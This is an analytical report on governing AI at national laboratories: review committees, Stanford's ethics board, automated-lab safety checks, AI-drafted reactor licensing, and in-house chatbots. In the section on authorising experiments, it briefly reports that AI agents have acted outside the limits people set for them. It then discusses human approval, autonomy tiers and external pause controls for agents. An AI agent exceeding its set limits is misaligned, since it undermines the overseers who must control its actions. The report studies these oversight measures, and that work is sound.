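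Baweja and colleagues also contradict themselves about sensitive data. Under their matrix, a project with classified data on a system approved for that data is low-risk for privacy, and it could be exempt if the other rows were low too. But their description of full review includes projects that involve classified, proprietary or personal information, with no exception for approved systems. At a laboratory that does national security work, the two readings could lead to very different caseloads. The stricter reading also creates a practical problem, because an outside member of the public would normally need a security clearance to review a classified project, and they do not explain how the committee would find members of the public with clearances.

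### A biology project in the matrix

A team might want to use a generative model to propose new versions of an enzyme that helps turn plant waste into fuel. The model would learn from public protein sequences, and biologists would make the most promising versions and measure how well they work.

Validity is low-risk because the team knows the enzyme and can test the predictions. Fairness is low-risk because the output does not directly affect people. Safety is low-risk because a failed design would produce an enzyme that does nothing useful, and security is low-risk because the work runs on approved laboratory computers. Accountability is medium-risk because the team plans to publish a paper in which many of the designs came from the model. Privacy is also medium-risk because a successful enzyme could become valuable intellectual property. The project therefore gets expedited review by one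 committee member.

This outcome has little to do with biology. If the team planned neither to publish nor to produce anything commercially sensitive, every row would be rated low and the project would be exempt. If the model contributed much of the paper's reasoning and conclusions, accountability would be rated high-risk and six people would have to review the project. The enzyme and the model would be the same in all three cases, and the director would never have to rate how useful the trained model might be to someone who wanted to design a harmful protein.

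### Problems with the design

The missing row for misuse is the most serious problem. Baweja and colleagues define safety as the absence of unintended harm and leave intentional misuse to security. But the security row covers attacks on the AI system, such as stealing its data or making it fail. A model that worked perfectly and resisted every attack would be low-risk in both rows, even if it gave a stranger dangerous information.

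PNNL can reasonably point out that its application forms cover malicious use, but the forms only help once the director has decided that a project needs review. The full form has a question about the resulting dangers to human safety, and the expedited form requires the team to explain why the risk is minimal even if someone misuses the system. The domain expert would also look for dangers particular to the field, and a biosafety committee may separately review the laboratory work. However, a project that is low-risk in all six rows is exempt, so its manager never has to answer the question about misuse, and expedited review may not involve a domain expert. Adding a seventh row for harmful uses of the results by other people would be a simple fix.

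Screening also depends heavily on what the project manager reports. The manager, who wants to start on time, must judge whether the project "significantly" involves generative AI, and Baweja and colleagues do not define "significantly". If the manager decides that it does not, the project will probably never reach the committee, even if it relies on another kind of AI. For example, a conventional machine-learning model that predicts which chemicals are toxic could escape review, although its results might be as open to misuse as a chatbot's.

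In defence of this arrangement, the manager usually knows the project best, and IRBs also rely on researchers' descriptions. The director, rather than the manager, chooses the tier and can ask further questions, but can hardly ask about a risk that nobody has mentioned. The proposal does not include a check on how often the screening goes wrong. The committee could find out by reviewing a random sample of the projects that managers reported as not involving generative AI, and of the exempt projects.

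Another difficulty is that most of the examples of projects that need full review would be more typical of a technology company or a police department than of a laboratory with particle beams and toxic chemicals. The examples are autonomous vehicles, facial recognition, predictive policing, customised education, personalised marketing and employee monitoring. None involves a robot that runs experiments or a model that designs biological molecules.

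The list is only illustrative, and some of its examples could apply to PNNL. A laboratory with security sponsors may well work on facial recognition, and any large employer could monitor its staff with AI. The general criteria for full review also include autonomous decisions with significant consequences and safety-critical recommendations, which would cover a dangerous robot. But people often classify an unfamiliar case by looking for a similar example. A director rating a chemistry robot would find none on the list and would have to reason from the general criteria.

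### What PNNL did next

In September 2024, Baweja and colleagues described procedures that PNNL had "not yet" implemented. PNNL (2026) posted their report on its website on 6 January 2026, with a summary that still presents the committee as a proposal. It is unclear whether the committee has ever met, and there are no public figures for applications, changes or rejections.

Parts of the work did spread. PNNL used a modified version of the matrix in the training for its in-house chatbot, where users rate the risk of their own requests. The team also helped write a toolkit for the other laboratories that Battelle manages, with advice on AI policy, training materials and how to set up an AI advisory board. Battelle's leadership approved the toolkit for wider use. Researchers at the University of Utah also agreed to try the matrix.

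Training and self-assessment understandably moved first, because they require few resources and delay nobody. A committee would need many experts, regular meetings and the authority to delay a project that a sponsor has paid for. But self-assessment removes the independent reviewer, who is the main reason to copy an IRB.

### Boards at other laboratories

Sandia's AI Board of Directors is working with the leaders of two national AI programmes to bring AI into the laboratory's mission work through demonstration projects, use cases and especially difficult "lighthouse problems" (Sandia Lab News, 2026). Sandia's leaders are committed to doing this safely and securely. But a board that both promotes and reviews AI projects may be reluctant to stop one it has encouraged. It is not clear whether Sandia's board can block a project, or how many it has examined.

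Berkeley Lab has an AI steering committee, whose powers are also unclear. For everyday decisions, the laboratory's guide to AI services tells staff to choose a task, read the AI policy, and then decide for themselves whether the work needs "a Lab-managed AI subscription or other approval". Staff who are unsure can write to the computing or policy team. This process is quick and probably suits most office work, but staff who wrongly believe they need no approval have no reason to write.

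Berkeley Lab forbids staff to distribute a model they have developed without consulting its intellectual property office. This consultation is a useful time to consider misuse, because a laboratory cannot easily recall a model that others have downloaded. But intellectual property offices deal mainly with ownership and licences, so a review of dangerous uses would probably need other specialists.

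Berkeley Lab's research-compliance office also publishes guidelines for scientists, *Generative AI Tools in Research*, which ban them from putting sensitive, proprietary or unpublished data into generative AI tools and from using such tools for peer review. The guidelines refer them to DOE's Policy 203.1. Researchers may follow the policy even where it does not bind them.

The laboratories also compare their approaches. In August 2025, Idaho National Laboratory hosted a round table whose participants included Argonne, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, PNNL and Sandia (Idaho National Laboratory, *National labs launch AI collaboration at Idaho roundtable*, 2025). Sessions covered security frameworks, legal guardrails and ways to measure success, and the stated aim was to deploy AI faster. The round table could help laboratories agree on common standards, but it does not review projects.

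### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, a board whose results are public, started in 2020. It covers risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, which IRBs leave out. The board has leverage because the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) does not release a grant until the researchers have completed the review.

Applicants write a statement, usually about a page long for small grants, on the risks of their project and what they will do about them. HAI first chooses the proposals it wants to fund on merit. At least two academics from different fields then read each one, score their concern from 1 to 5, and write comments. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases. It passes some projects with comments only and requires other teams to reply, sometimes more than once. It can recommend that HAI refuse funding,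 but HAI makes the final decision. PNNL's committee would have more formal power, since its rejections would be binding.

Bernstein and colleagues studied the board's first year and also published a peer-reviewed account in *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). The board reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It required a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41.

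Stanford's panel approved every project, but for 26 of the 35 small ones (74%) it raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. These researchers had been told to think about risks, and they knew that a panel would read their statements. PNNL's project managers would start with two yes-or-no questions, so they could easily miss as much. The comparison is imperfect because Stanford's panel looked for broad social harms and PNNL's matrix is narrower. Even so, it is the best evidence here that self-reporting is a weak basis for screening.

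Stanford's organisers also learned that people tend to play down the risks they report. In early statements, researchers named a danger and then argued that it was unlikely. The organisers then required each team to describe a strategy for reducing the risk and show how the project's design would apply it. PNNL's application forms have similar questions, but exempt projects would not have to answer them.

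The evidence that the review changed projects is weaker. Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said the process had influenced their project's design. All said they would take part again, though 37% of those who had not had to reply to the panel would take part again only if it were compulsory. Only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change. One of the four had reorganised a study of buildings around how to protect occupants' privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their projects later. One said the panel's advice had come too late because the team had already collected its data.

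Four out of 16 is a more cautious estimate than 58%, because it rests on changes that people could describe. The study had no comparison group and no record of what researchers thought beforehand. Some researchers had applied to the programme because of the review, so they were probably more interested in ethics than most. Researchers from outside the board conducted the interviews, which reduces the pressure to be polite about the review, but the people who designed the review wrote the study.

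One large project planned AI tutors, and the review panel worried that schools would use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing tools that assume a teacher is in the room, a constraint specific enough to check later.

Another team planned to develop non-invasive sensing of stress at work, which an employer could use for surveillance. After two rounds of discussion, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. Those explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from buying the technology and ignoring the protections.

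The board was also lenient with a project on analysing satellite and other remote-sensing images. The researchers admitted that authoritarian governments could use their models for mass surveillance, but argued that such governments already had better data. Panel members objected that naming a malicious use does nothing to prevent it, but they still approved the project without requiring the researchers to reply.

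Misuse has been one of the most common risks. Stanford HAI (2024) reported in a submission to the National Science Foundation that the board had reviewed more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. The submission has no new figures on how many teams changed their plans. The percentages come from a university's projects, many of them in medicine and education, so a laboratory's would differ. But a risk that appears in most of Stanford's AI projects deserves a row in PNNL's matrix.

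In one Stanford case close to the work of a national laboratory, a team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals are toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers used the examples in the board's template and realised that someone could use the tool to find poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it. The panel encouraged them to go further, because the tool would attract malicious users. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the board.

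The board had no ready answer either, so it began developing a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a framework on that subject in November 2024. Hadly reports that the framework includes procedures for stopping a project when the risks outweigh the benefits. Under PNNL's rules, by contrast, a non-generative toxicity predictor would probably never have reached the committee.

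### Review at publication

Scientific conferences review AI research at a much later stage. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) gives figures from two of the largest. NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines in 2021, and that year it accepted several papers on condition that their authors made changes and rejected one on ethical grounds. ICLR's organisers screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023.

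Conference reviews cover work from many institutions, including some with no board of their own, and a conference can refuse to publish a paper. But by then the researchers have already built the model and may have released it. Laboratories also do classified and proprietary work that never goes to a conference. It is much easier to change the design of a hazardous project if the review happens before the money is spent.

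## Review of AI in experiments, automated laboratories and nuclear facilities

Laboratories review hazardous work before it starts, under safety rules much older than generative AI. These rules still apply to the research that DOE's generative AI policy leaves out. But most of them start from a physical hazard, such as a toxic chemical or a virus, so whether a review catches a risky use of AI often depends on what the AI is connected to.

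### Older safety systems and what triggers them

The broadest of these systems is integrated safety management, which DOE requires through a clause in its operating contracts. It has five steps:

1. Define the scope of the work.
2. Analyse the hazards.
3. Develop controls for the hazards and put them in place.
4. Perform the work within those controls.
5. Collect feedback and improve.

The five-step safety review applies to any work that could hurt workers, the public or the environment. A chatbot that summarises papers adds no hazard worth analysing, but a furnace or a robot arm does, and the software that runs such equipment is reviewed along with it. Safety reviewers analyse a defined task, while an automated laboratory may choose a new task every hour. A laboratory can deal with this by analysing a range of permitted materials, quantities and temperatures, then programming the equipment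 to refuse anything outside that range. However, the five steps do not require a laboratory to treat a new version of an AI model as a change in the work, so a team could replace the software that picks its experiments and see no need for a new hazard analysis.

The rule is stricter for nuclear facilities, where the contractor must keep a documented safety analysis, which describes the facility, its possible accidents and its protections, and must check proposed changes against it. DOE must approve any change that goes beyond what it has already approved. Software that took over the controls of a reactor would almost certainly trigger this check. That could soon matter at Idaho National Laboratory, where the PROMETHEUS project with the chip company Nvidia aims to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear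 Deployment Timelines*. Software that only drafts the safety analysis would not trigger the check, because it doesn't change the reactor.

Biosafety review also begins only when someone proposes physical work. DOE's worker-safety regulation requires each contractor that works with disease-causing biological agents to have a biosafety committee review the work, and National Institutes of Health guidelines add experiments with recombinant or synthetic DNA. A model that designs proteins doesn't trigger either requirement. The committee reviews a design only when someone at the laboratory wants to make it, and never reviews designs that another institution makes after downloading a model.

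In May 2024, the White House published a policy on biological research that could be misused or could make pathogens more dangerous. Its binding requirements covered work with biological agents, but it also encouraged institutions to oversee computer models that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen or toxin. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, and it is unclear whether a final replacement was in force in late 2026. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, July 2026) said that biosecurity policy still did not address the combination of capable AI models and laboratories that people can operate remotely.

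Classification review depends on information rather than a hazard, so a model can trigger it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is classified from the moment it exists. A model may therefore need review because it trained on classified data or because it combined public facts into a classified answer. A classification officer cannot read a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, as they would read a report. The officer can only ask the model questions, which may not reveal all the classified information it can produce.

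Export control applies when controlled goods, software or technical information go abroad or to a foreign national inside the United States. A model can be controlled, for instance if it is software for a controlled nuclear process. In January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced a control on the weights of the largest closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule. Information that a laboratory lawfully publishes is mostly exempt, so a laboratory may need a licence to email a model to a foreign colleague even if it would not need one to publish the model.

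Stanford's toxicity predictor would probably not be reviewed under any of these systems. The work uses public data, involves no handling of chemicals and is published openly, so it includes none of the hazards, secrets or controlled transfers that would trigger a review.

### From a proposal to a robot's action

Older review systems can identify an automated laboratory more easily because it has physical equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that autonomously selects, executes and analyses physical experiments within a defined field. A laboratory with robots qualifies only if the results of one experiment determine which experiment comes next.

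The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which makes inorganic powders, is one of the best-known examples. In the team's original paper, published in *Nature* in 2023, an experiment went as follows:

1. Researchers chose target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, and left out those likely to react with air.
2. A model trained on published recipes proposed up to five combinations of starting powders for each target, and another model proposed a temperature.
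3. A robot weighed and mixed the powders and put the mixture into a crucible.
4. A robotic arm loaded the crucible into a furnace.
5. After the sample cooled, another robot ground it up, and an instrument measured how it scattered X-rays.
6. Software worked out which compounds the sample contained. If less than half of it was the target, an algorithm proposed a new recipe and the process began again.

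People have the most control at the start, when they choose the targets and stock the powders, because the robot can use only what has been loaded. The best place for an automatic check is between the second and third steps, when software can compare the recipe with the permitted materials and temperatures before any powder moves. A separate limit on the furnace can prevent overheating even if the recipe software is wrong. Someone can still press an emergency stop once the loop is running, but the A-Lab ran around the clock for 17 days, too long for anyone to watch every crucible.

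A list of permitted ingredients also misses dangers that come from combining or heating them. For example, many sulphates are safe to handle at room temperature but release toxic gas when hot enough. A check would have to predict the reaction, or the laboratory would have to design its ventilation for the worst gas any permitted recipe could produce.

If a recipe injured a technician, the contractor would answer to DOE under the worker-safety regulation, but responsibility inside the laboratory is less clear. The safety reviewer approved a range of recipes but not this specific one, the developer trained the model but did not run it, and the operator may have been asleep when it ran. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues point out that responsibility is even harder to assign when an AI agent at one institution controls an instrument at another, since the two may never have agreed who is liable.

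The best-documented failure at the A-Lab was a scientific error that hurt nobody. The 2023 paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recount that later analysis showed many of them were ordered versions of known disordered materials. The software interpreted the X-ray data less well than a human expert would, and one compound had leaked from the training data. In a correction published in 2026, the team redefined "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform rather than to science.

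The robots had worked correctly, and no furnace limit or emergency stop would have caught the mistake. Finding it required an expert to re-examine the measurements. Safety review and scientific review therefore need separate checks, although a wrong result can become a safety problem later if somebody builds something with the material.

### Proposals for authorisation, screening and records

Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, suggest that a person should explicitly authorise every physical experiment an AI system initiates, and that each authorisation should be logged. They would apply the same rule to irreversible interventions and to the release of agents that can modify themselves. They want institutional review boards and commercial "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote customers, to adopt the rule as a minimum. They consider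 ordinary-language instructions to an agent an inadequate safeguard because agents have acted outside the limits people set for them. But they admit that nobody has settled what a good approval screen would look like in a working laboratory.

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues focus on the point where a digital design becomes a physical action, where they want screening, audits and a reliable way for a person to override the system. Screening is still largely voluntary. Someone can design an experiment on a laptop in one country and have robots carry it out in another, so one proposal they cite would require cloud laboratories to check who their customers are, as companies that sell synthetic DNA already do under a voluntary scheme. They also recommend checking high-consequence actions against measurements that the agent does not control. If an agent misreads a pressure sensor, for example,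 a separate gauge might reveal the error, but asking the agent to check its own reasoning won't.

These checks depend on provenance records, which document how a result came about. In *Inspectable AI for Science*, Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) list the minimum contents of a record of AI use: the model and its version, its settings, the prompts, the outputs, and the changes people made afterwards. For automated experiments, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues add the plan, the commands to each tool, the data versions, the human approvals and any evaluation results. When an instrument discards data to save space, they want the record to show what it removed and why.

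Binkyte and colleagues demonstrated their idea on a literature review, so it is unproven for experiments. Their example shows one way to handle confidential work. They withheld the prompts but published a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. An inspector who later gets access to a prompt can use the hash to confirm that it is unaltered. The inspector cannot tell from the hash whether the prompt was appropriate, and the hash is useless if the laboratory has deleted the prompt. Argonne's Argo chatbot keeps no logs, and if an automated laboratory did the same, an accident there would be much harder to investigate.

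The July 2026 roadmap turns some of these ideas into milestones. It comes from a network of researchers at national laboratories, universities and companies, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory published it. It reassesses 14 milestones from the previous year and adds four, to be reached within two years:

| Milestone | Status in July 2026 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| M1: common interfaces for instruments | Partial | Year 1 |
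| M2: complete workflows across institutions | Partial | Year 2 |
| M3: open computing network, fault tolerance and simulated copies of equipment | Open | Year 2 |
| M4: national framework for instruments | Open | Year 2 |
| M5: AI-generated descriptions of data | Partial | Year 1 |
| M6: shared data network and governance | Open | Year 2 |
| M7: near-real-time processing and AI provenance | Partial | Year 2 |
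| M8: language models that coordinate experiments, with verification | Partial | Year 1 |
| M9: shared knowledge across facilities | Open | Year 2 |
| M10: standard interfaces for agents from different vendors | Reframed | Year 1 |
| M11: fast coordination of agents that verifies every request | Open | Year 2 |
| M12: networks in which agents can find each other | Partial | Year 2 |
| M13: national education consortium | Open | Year 1 |
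| M14: virtual laboratories and assessment of human-AI work | Open | Year 2 |
| M15: verification and validation from start to finish | New | Year 1 |
| M16: benchmark for reproducibility and efficiency | New | Year 1 |
| M17: screening where software meets equipment | New | Year 1 |
| M18: agent identity and governance across institutions | New | Year 2 |

None of the 14 older milestones has the status "achieved". The order of the new milestones is also awkward, because screening (M17) comes a year before a shared system for identifying agents (M18). During that year, a cloud laboratory could check whether an experiment looks dangerous but might not be able to tell reliably whose agent had requested it. The roadmap is not binding and sets no measurable test for either milestone, so a laboratory could claim to have reached M17 with a very simple filter.

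### Does human approval work?

The delay caused by human approval, which is the usual objection to it, depends on the experiment. The A-Lab's original paper reported 355 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. If a chemist spent five minutes on each, approval would take less than two hours a day, which is little staff time for a facility with furnaces and robots. The chemist could also approve a batch in the evening for the robots to run overnight, as long as the software did not then change the recipes. Approval is much less practical for an agent that adjusts an instrument every second.

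A bigger problem is that people stop paying attention. A chemist who has approved 500 harmless recipes is likely to approve the next one after only a glance. The log will show a name, a time and a decision whether or not the chemist thought about the recipe. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) cites a similar warning that a fast stream of agent actions can overload supervisors until review becomes routine approval. DeBardeleben adds that checking every step would erase much of the benefit of using agents.

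DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos, would instead divide actions into those on which an agent may only advise, those that need approval, and those it may carry out alone. Every consequential action would have a named owner at the institution, even if nobody chose the intermediate steps. Controls outside the agent could pause it at machine speed and would keep enough context for a person to understand what had happened. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues propose a compatible rule for deciding which actions need approval, under which an agent's freedom should match the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions and grow only with evidence of its reliability.

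This is more convincing than having people approve every action, since it saves their attention for decisions where they can make a difference. But somebody still has to sort the actions correctly, and the sulphate recipe would probably look routine. Submitting a few deliberately unsafe recipes with the furnace disabled would show how many the reviewers catch. None of the three proposals reports such a test.

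### Turning machine results into trusted evidence

DeBardeleben's October 2026 essay also makes a wider argument about what laboratories are for. If AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all scientific work on a computer, he argues, ideas, code and analyses would be plentiful. Four things would stay scarce: choosing which questions to pursue, access to the physical world, working out which claims the evidence supports, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

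His example is a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations cut them to 40. The programme picks six to make, but the instrument's schedule has room for only two. More computing power would produce more candidates but no more instrument time. He concludes that national laboratories should specialise in turning machine-generated results into trusted evidence through controlled experiments, expert judgement and accountable authority. An automated laboratory could run low-risk experiments by itself, but a separate review would decide whether a result counted as evidence. Such a review might well have caught the A-Lab's mistake before publication.

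DeBardeleben raises the objection that if AI becomes so good at reasoning, it should also get better at choosing questions and checking results. He replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made, and that public authority has to come from an institution. The first point seems right, but where authority comes from is partly a choice, because governments could let institutions rely on automated decisions and hold the institutions responsible afterwards.

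The argument also applies more strongly to some laboratories than to others. DeBardeleben concedes that a laboratory has no special advantage in work that needs only a computer and public information, such as much of pure mathematics. The weapons laboratories are a partial exception because they hold classified data that nobody else has. DeBardeleben works at one of the weapons laboratories, so he has an interest in the conclusion, and his essay includes no data on whether laboratories are good at this kind of validation. The A-Lab is also at a national laboratory, and the correction to its paper came more than two years after publication.

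### The 208-page reactor licence document

The most publicised test of AI in nuclear safety work took place in early 2026. In March the Department of Energy (DOE, 2026) announced that an AI tool had converted one of its preliminary safety analyses into 208 pages of licensing material for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in one day, and said a team would typically need four to six weeks. DOE can authorise demonstration reactors through its own process, but a company needs an NRC licence to build a commercial reactor in the United States, and the two processes use different documents.

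Gordian, an AI tool made by the start-up Everstar, drafted part of a license application for a generic high-temperature gas reactor design, in a project that also involved Microsoft and the Idaho and Argonne laboratories. The draft covered only chapter 5 of an application, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), although FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* called it a "license application". Gordian searched the source documents, all of them public, for relevant passages and wrote text with citations. Experts had written detailed instructions for each step, including which NRC requirements each section had to meet and how the tool should check its own work.

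DOE says "an expert" then evaluated the output for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, while Everstar (2026) refers to "expert reviewers". The public accounts do not include the number of statements checked, the number that were wrong or the time the review took. DOE was still developing a scoring system when it announced the result. FedScoop lists the NRC as a collaborator and DOE's announcement does not, but neither reports that the NRC reviewed the document.

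A DOE spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert reviewer found the document consistent with a "Revision 0", or first draft, which is a more modest assessment than the one in the announcement. The tool also had trouble telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a reactor normally runs at up to 750°C and must never exceed 900°C. A document that gave 900°C as the top of the operating range would remove the safety margin. A reviewer who only checked numbers against sources could easily miss the error, because the number would be correct and have a valid citation.

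The tool's speed doesn't show how often such errors occur. Comparing one day with four to six weeks is also a poor measure of speed, because no human team did the same task alongside the tool. The one-day figure excludes the time experts spent writing instructions beforehand and checking the text afterwards. At ten minutes a page, one expert would need about 35 hours to check 208 pages. The tool could still save a lot of time, but less than the reported difference.

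The document is also a small part of a long process. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) reports that NuScale's licensing effort around 2020 took about seven years and $500 million, while a more recent executive order sets a target of 18 months. Dave, who works at Argonne, analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced-reactor applications and found that 95% of interactions between applicants and the NRC involved no blocking issue. This supports using AI to speed up routine exchanges, but gives no reason to trust it with the remaining 5%, where a safety problem could stop a reactor.

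Idaho had already designed a better test for a different tool, made by Microsoft. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) proposed having the tool write a safety analysis for a reactor test facility that already had a DOE-approved one. The evaluation team would check for false statements and whether repeated runs gave similar content. Experts who had not worked on the approved document would then score the AI's version against it, and DOE staff would finally review a version as if it were a real submission. This design could measure accuracy because it has a reference document and independent judges.

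The case study that followed was smaller. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had the tool write one chapter, a general description of the site and an overview of the safety case, for a hypothetical reactor in the same facility. They compared the tool with other AI models, varied its settings and asked experts for their opinion, but did not include the mock review by DOE. The experts judged the chapter an acceptable first draft and expected such tools to cut the work by about half, though the study did not measure this saving. DOE's March announcement also mentions a possible 50% reduction in both writing and regulatory review, a figure the proposed test method lists as a potential benefit. The tool used GPT-4o, an old model that Microsoft's government cloud was about to retire, so newer versions may do better.

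Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to using AI to write nuclear licensing documents at all. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about why a plant is safe and to compare possible designs, and that AI-written documents cannot serve that purpose. They also warn that a tiny mistake can have cascading consequences. Engineers often find problems while trying to explain a design, and they lose that chance if software writes the explanation.

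Their objection is weaker against the Gordian trial, where experts had already done the safety analysis and the tool rearranged it for another regulator. DOE says the tool also identified missing information, which could help engineers find problems. The objection is much stronger against having a tool write the original analysis, as Idaho hopes to do, because people might not have thought through the dangers in an earlier document.

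DOE plans a pilot in a secure computing system, using real, approved safety analyses from willing companies. Companies are not waiting for the results. In November 2026, NuScale Power announced that it was expanding its use of Gordian in licensing and quality assurance after a pilot that it said produced "efficiency gains", but it gave no accuracy figures.

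## Incubators and in-house AI services

Many laboratory staff want a chatbot to fix their code or shorten a report, though most will never use AI to run a furnace or draft a reactor's safety analysis. No committee could review every request for a chatbot, so laboratories offer a tool they have already approved and set conditions on its use. PNNL called its version the AI Incubator, a name easily confused with Lawrence Livermore's AI Innovation Incubator, which is a research hub that brings the laboratory together with technology companies.

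### Livermore's hub for joint research

When Livermore opened its incubator in 2021, it had memoranda of understanding with Google, IBM and the chip company Nvidia. The laboratory planned to use the incubator for discussions that might lead to joint work on hardware, software and tools. It also moved existing projects under the incubator's name. In one, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the chip maker AMD were helping to combine AI with the El Capitan supercomputer to design fusion experiments. Others involved SambaNova and Cerebras, which make AI computers, and Aerotech, which makes precision motion equipment.

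The incubator's stated goal is to "advance AI for applied science at scale". LLNL uses it to promote a common vision of AI for applied science, which includes advising sponsors on policy; to work with outside partners; and to move the results into the laboratory's own programmes. LLNL seeks partners because most progress in AI happens elsewhere. Safety is not among these aims, although partners may receive datasets from the laboratory's experimental facilities. Any check on those datasets has to come from classification and export-control review, or from the terms of each agreement.

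The incubator's name does not make it a safeguard, though a research hub does not have to review its own safety. It has continued to operate since the Genesis Mission launched, as LLNL names it and the laboratory's Data Science Institute as the coordinators of the AI work that supports the mission. LLNL leads 10 first-phase Genesis projects and contributes to 19 others. The laboratory now stresses "trust, validation and responsible use" in its AI work generally, but does not make the incubator responsible for them.

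### PNNL's chatbot for staff

PNNL began releasing its AI Incubator Chat to staff in January 2024. The chatbot ran on a private instance of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Quentin Kreilmann, who leads the incubator, explained in FedScoop's *Pacific Northwest National Laboratory wants to curb AI’s worst side effects* that the laboratory introduced the chatbot partly to reduce the risk of staff leaking data through outside tools. His colleague Andy Cowell pointed out that some free chatbots use what people type to train their models. PNNL did not ban outside tools because it also wanted to encourage experiments with AI.

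The incubator has since become much larger. In June 2024, PNNL (2024) still described it as an "internal general-purpose generative AI tool". By September 2025 it was a programme of classes, events and AI tools behind the laboratory's firewall, according to PNNL's *Community Event Empowers People with AI Tools* (2025). More than half of the laboratory's 6,500 employees had tried the tools, and more than 2,000 took part in a typical month. Many of the tools were prototypes that PNNL had not yet released more widely. The programme was by then too large to count as a small trial, which is a good way to find a prototype's faults.

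### How an in-house service works as a control

An in-house chatbot can reduce risk at six points:

1. The laboratory chooses the models and arranges a private connection, so that the company behind a model does not train on the prompts.
2. Staff log in with a laboratory account. At Argonne, anyone using the Argo chatbot off-site also had to connect through the laboratory's private network.
3. New users accept terms of use and attend training before they get access.
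4. The terms limit the kinds of data that users may enter.
5. The service records who used it and when, and sometimes what they typed.
6. Users can ask a support team about anything that seems risky.

Software can enforce the first three, because a person without an account or training cannot get in. The data limits are weaker, because the chatbot will accept prohibited documents unless the laboratory adds a filter. The sixth point works only if users recognise that their request is risky.

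Argo did not log the text of messages, so an investigator could not reconstruct a leak. However, one Argonne employee told Wagman and colleagues that this was the better choice, because several thousand people at the laboratory might otherwise be able to see something a colleague had typed by mistake. A store of everyone's prompts would also attract thieves. Keeping prompts for only a few weeks, encrypted and open only to investigators, would reduce both risks. Some of the text survives anyway, because Argo lets users save conversations to their own computers, where the laboratory may have less control over them.

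### PNNL's briefing and simplified risk matrix

PNNL staff had to accept the terms of use and attend a 30-minute briefing before they could use the AI Incubator Chat. The briefing covered the tool's abilities and limits, which data staff could enter, and the principles in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Trainers also told users that they were as responsible for the chatbot's output as if they had written it themselves.

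The second half of the method was self-assessment. Baweja and colleagues adapted the risk matrix from their proposed review committee so that users could rate their own requests. The rows for validity, fairness, safety and transparency changed little, apart from replacing the project team with the individual user. The privacy and security rows changed more, because the laboratory's cybersecurity staff had already reviewed the tool:

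| Row | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Data follow all PNNL guidelines | Data seem to follow the guidelines, but the output could become business-sensitive | Data may break the guidelines and could include classified or personal information |
| Security | User follows PNNL's guidance and does not try to get around restrictions | User may not follow all the guidance, or tries to get around some restrictions | User deliberately tries to get around restrictions |

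Users could go ahead only if the request was low-risk. Otherwise, they were supposed to contact the team that ran the chatbot.

The two new rows mostly cover whether the user is breaking the rules. They can remind an honest person to check a document before pasting it, but someone who is deliberately evading a restriction is unlikely to report it to the team. The validity row, by contrast, can catch harmless requests, because it rates a request as high-risk if the user has limited understanding of the subject. Taken literally, this means a chemist would need to contact the team before asking the chatbot to explain an unfamiliar statistical method. Many users would probably ignore that rule, and might then take the rest of the matrix less seriously.

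PNNL could check whether people use the matrix by counting how often they contact the team. If thousands of users asked only a handful of questions in a year, most were probably not rating their requests. Baweja and colleagues do not give this count.

The team instead surveyed users after the training, and 247 responded. The survey asked how far they agreed, for example, that the guidelines were clear, that they understood the data rules, that the rules were sufficient to prevent misuse, and that they knew where to report harm. Respondents generally felt comfortable with the chatbot and considered their training adequate, but wanted clearer guidelines. In the briefings, people were still unsure when to disclose AI use in scientific papers. The team planned to add practice scenarios for such questions.

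Baweja and colleagues conclude that the survey shows such training can improve users' understanding. It cannot show this, because they did not question people before the training or compare them with untrained staff. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, so a user who had misunderstood the data rules could still report understanding them. Those who answered may also have been unusually interested. FedScoop reported in 2024 that about 2,000 PNNL staff had received AI training, although some may have received it after the survey.

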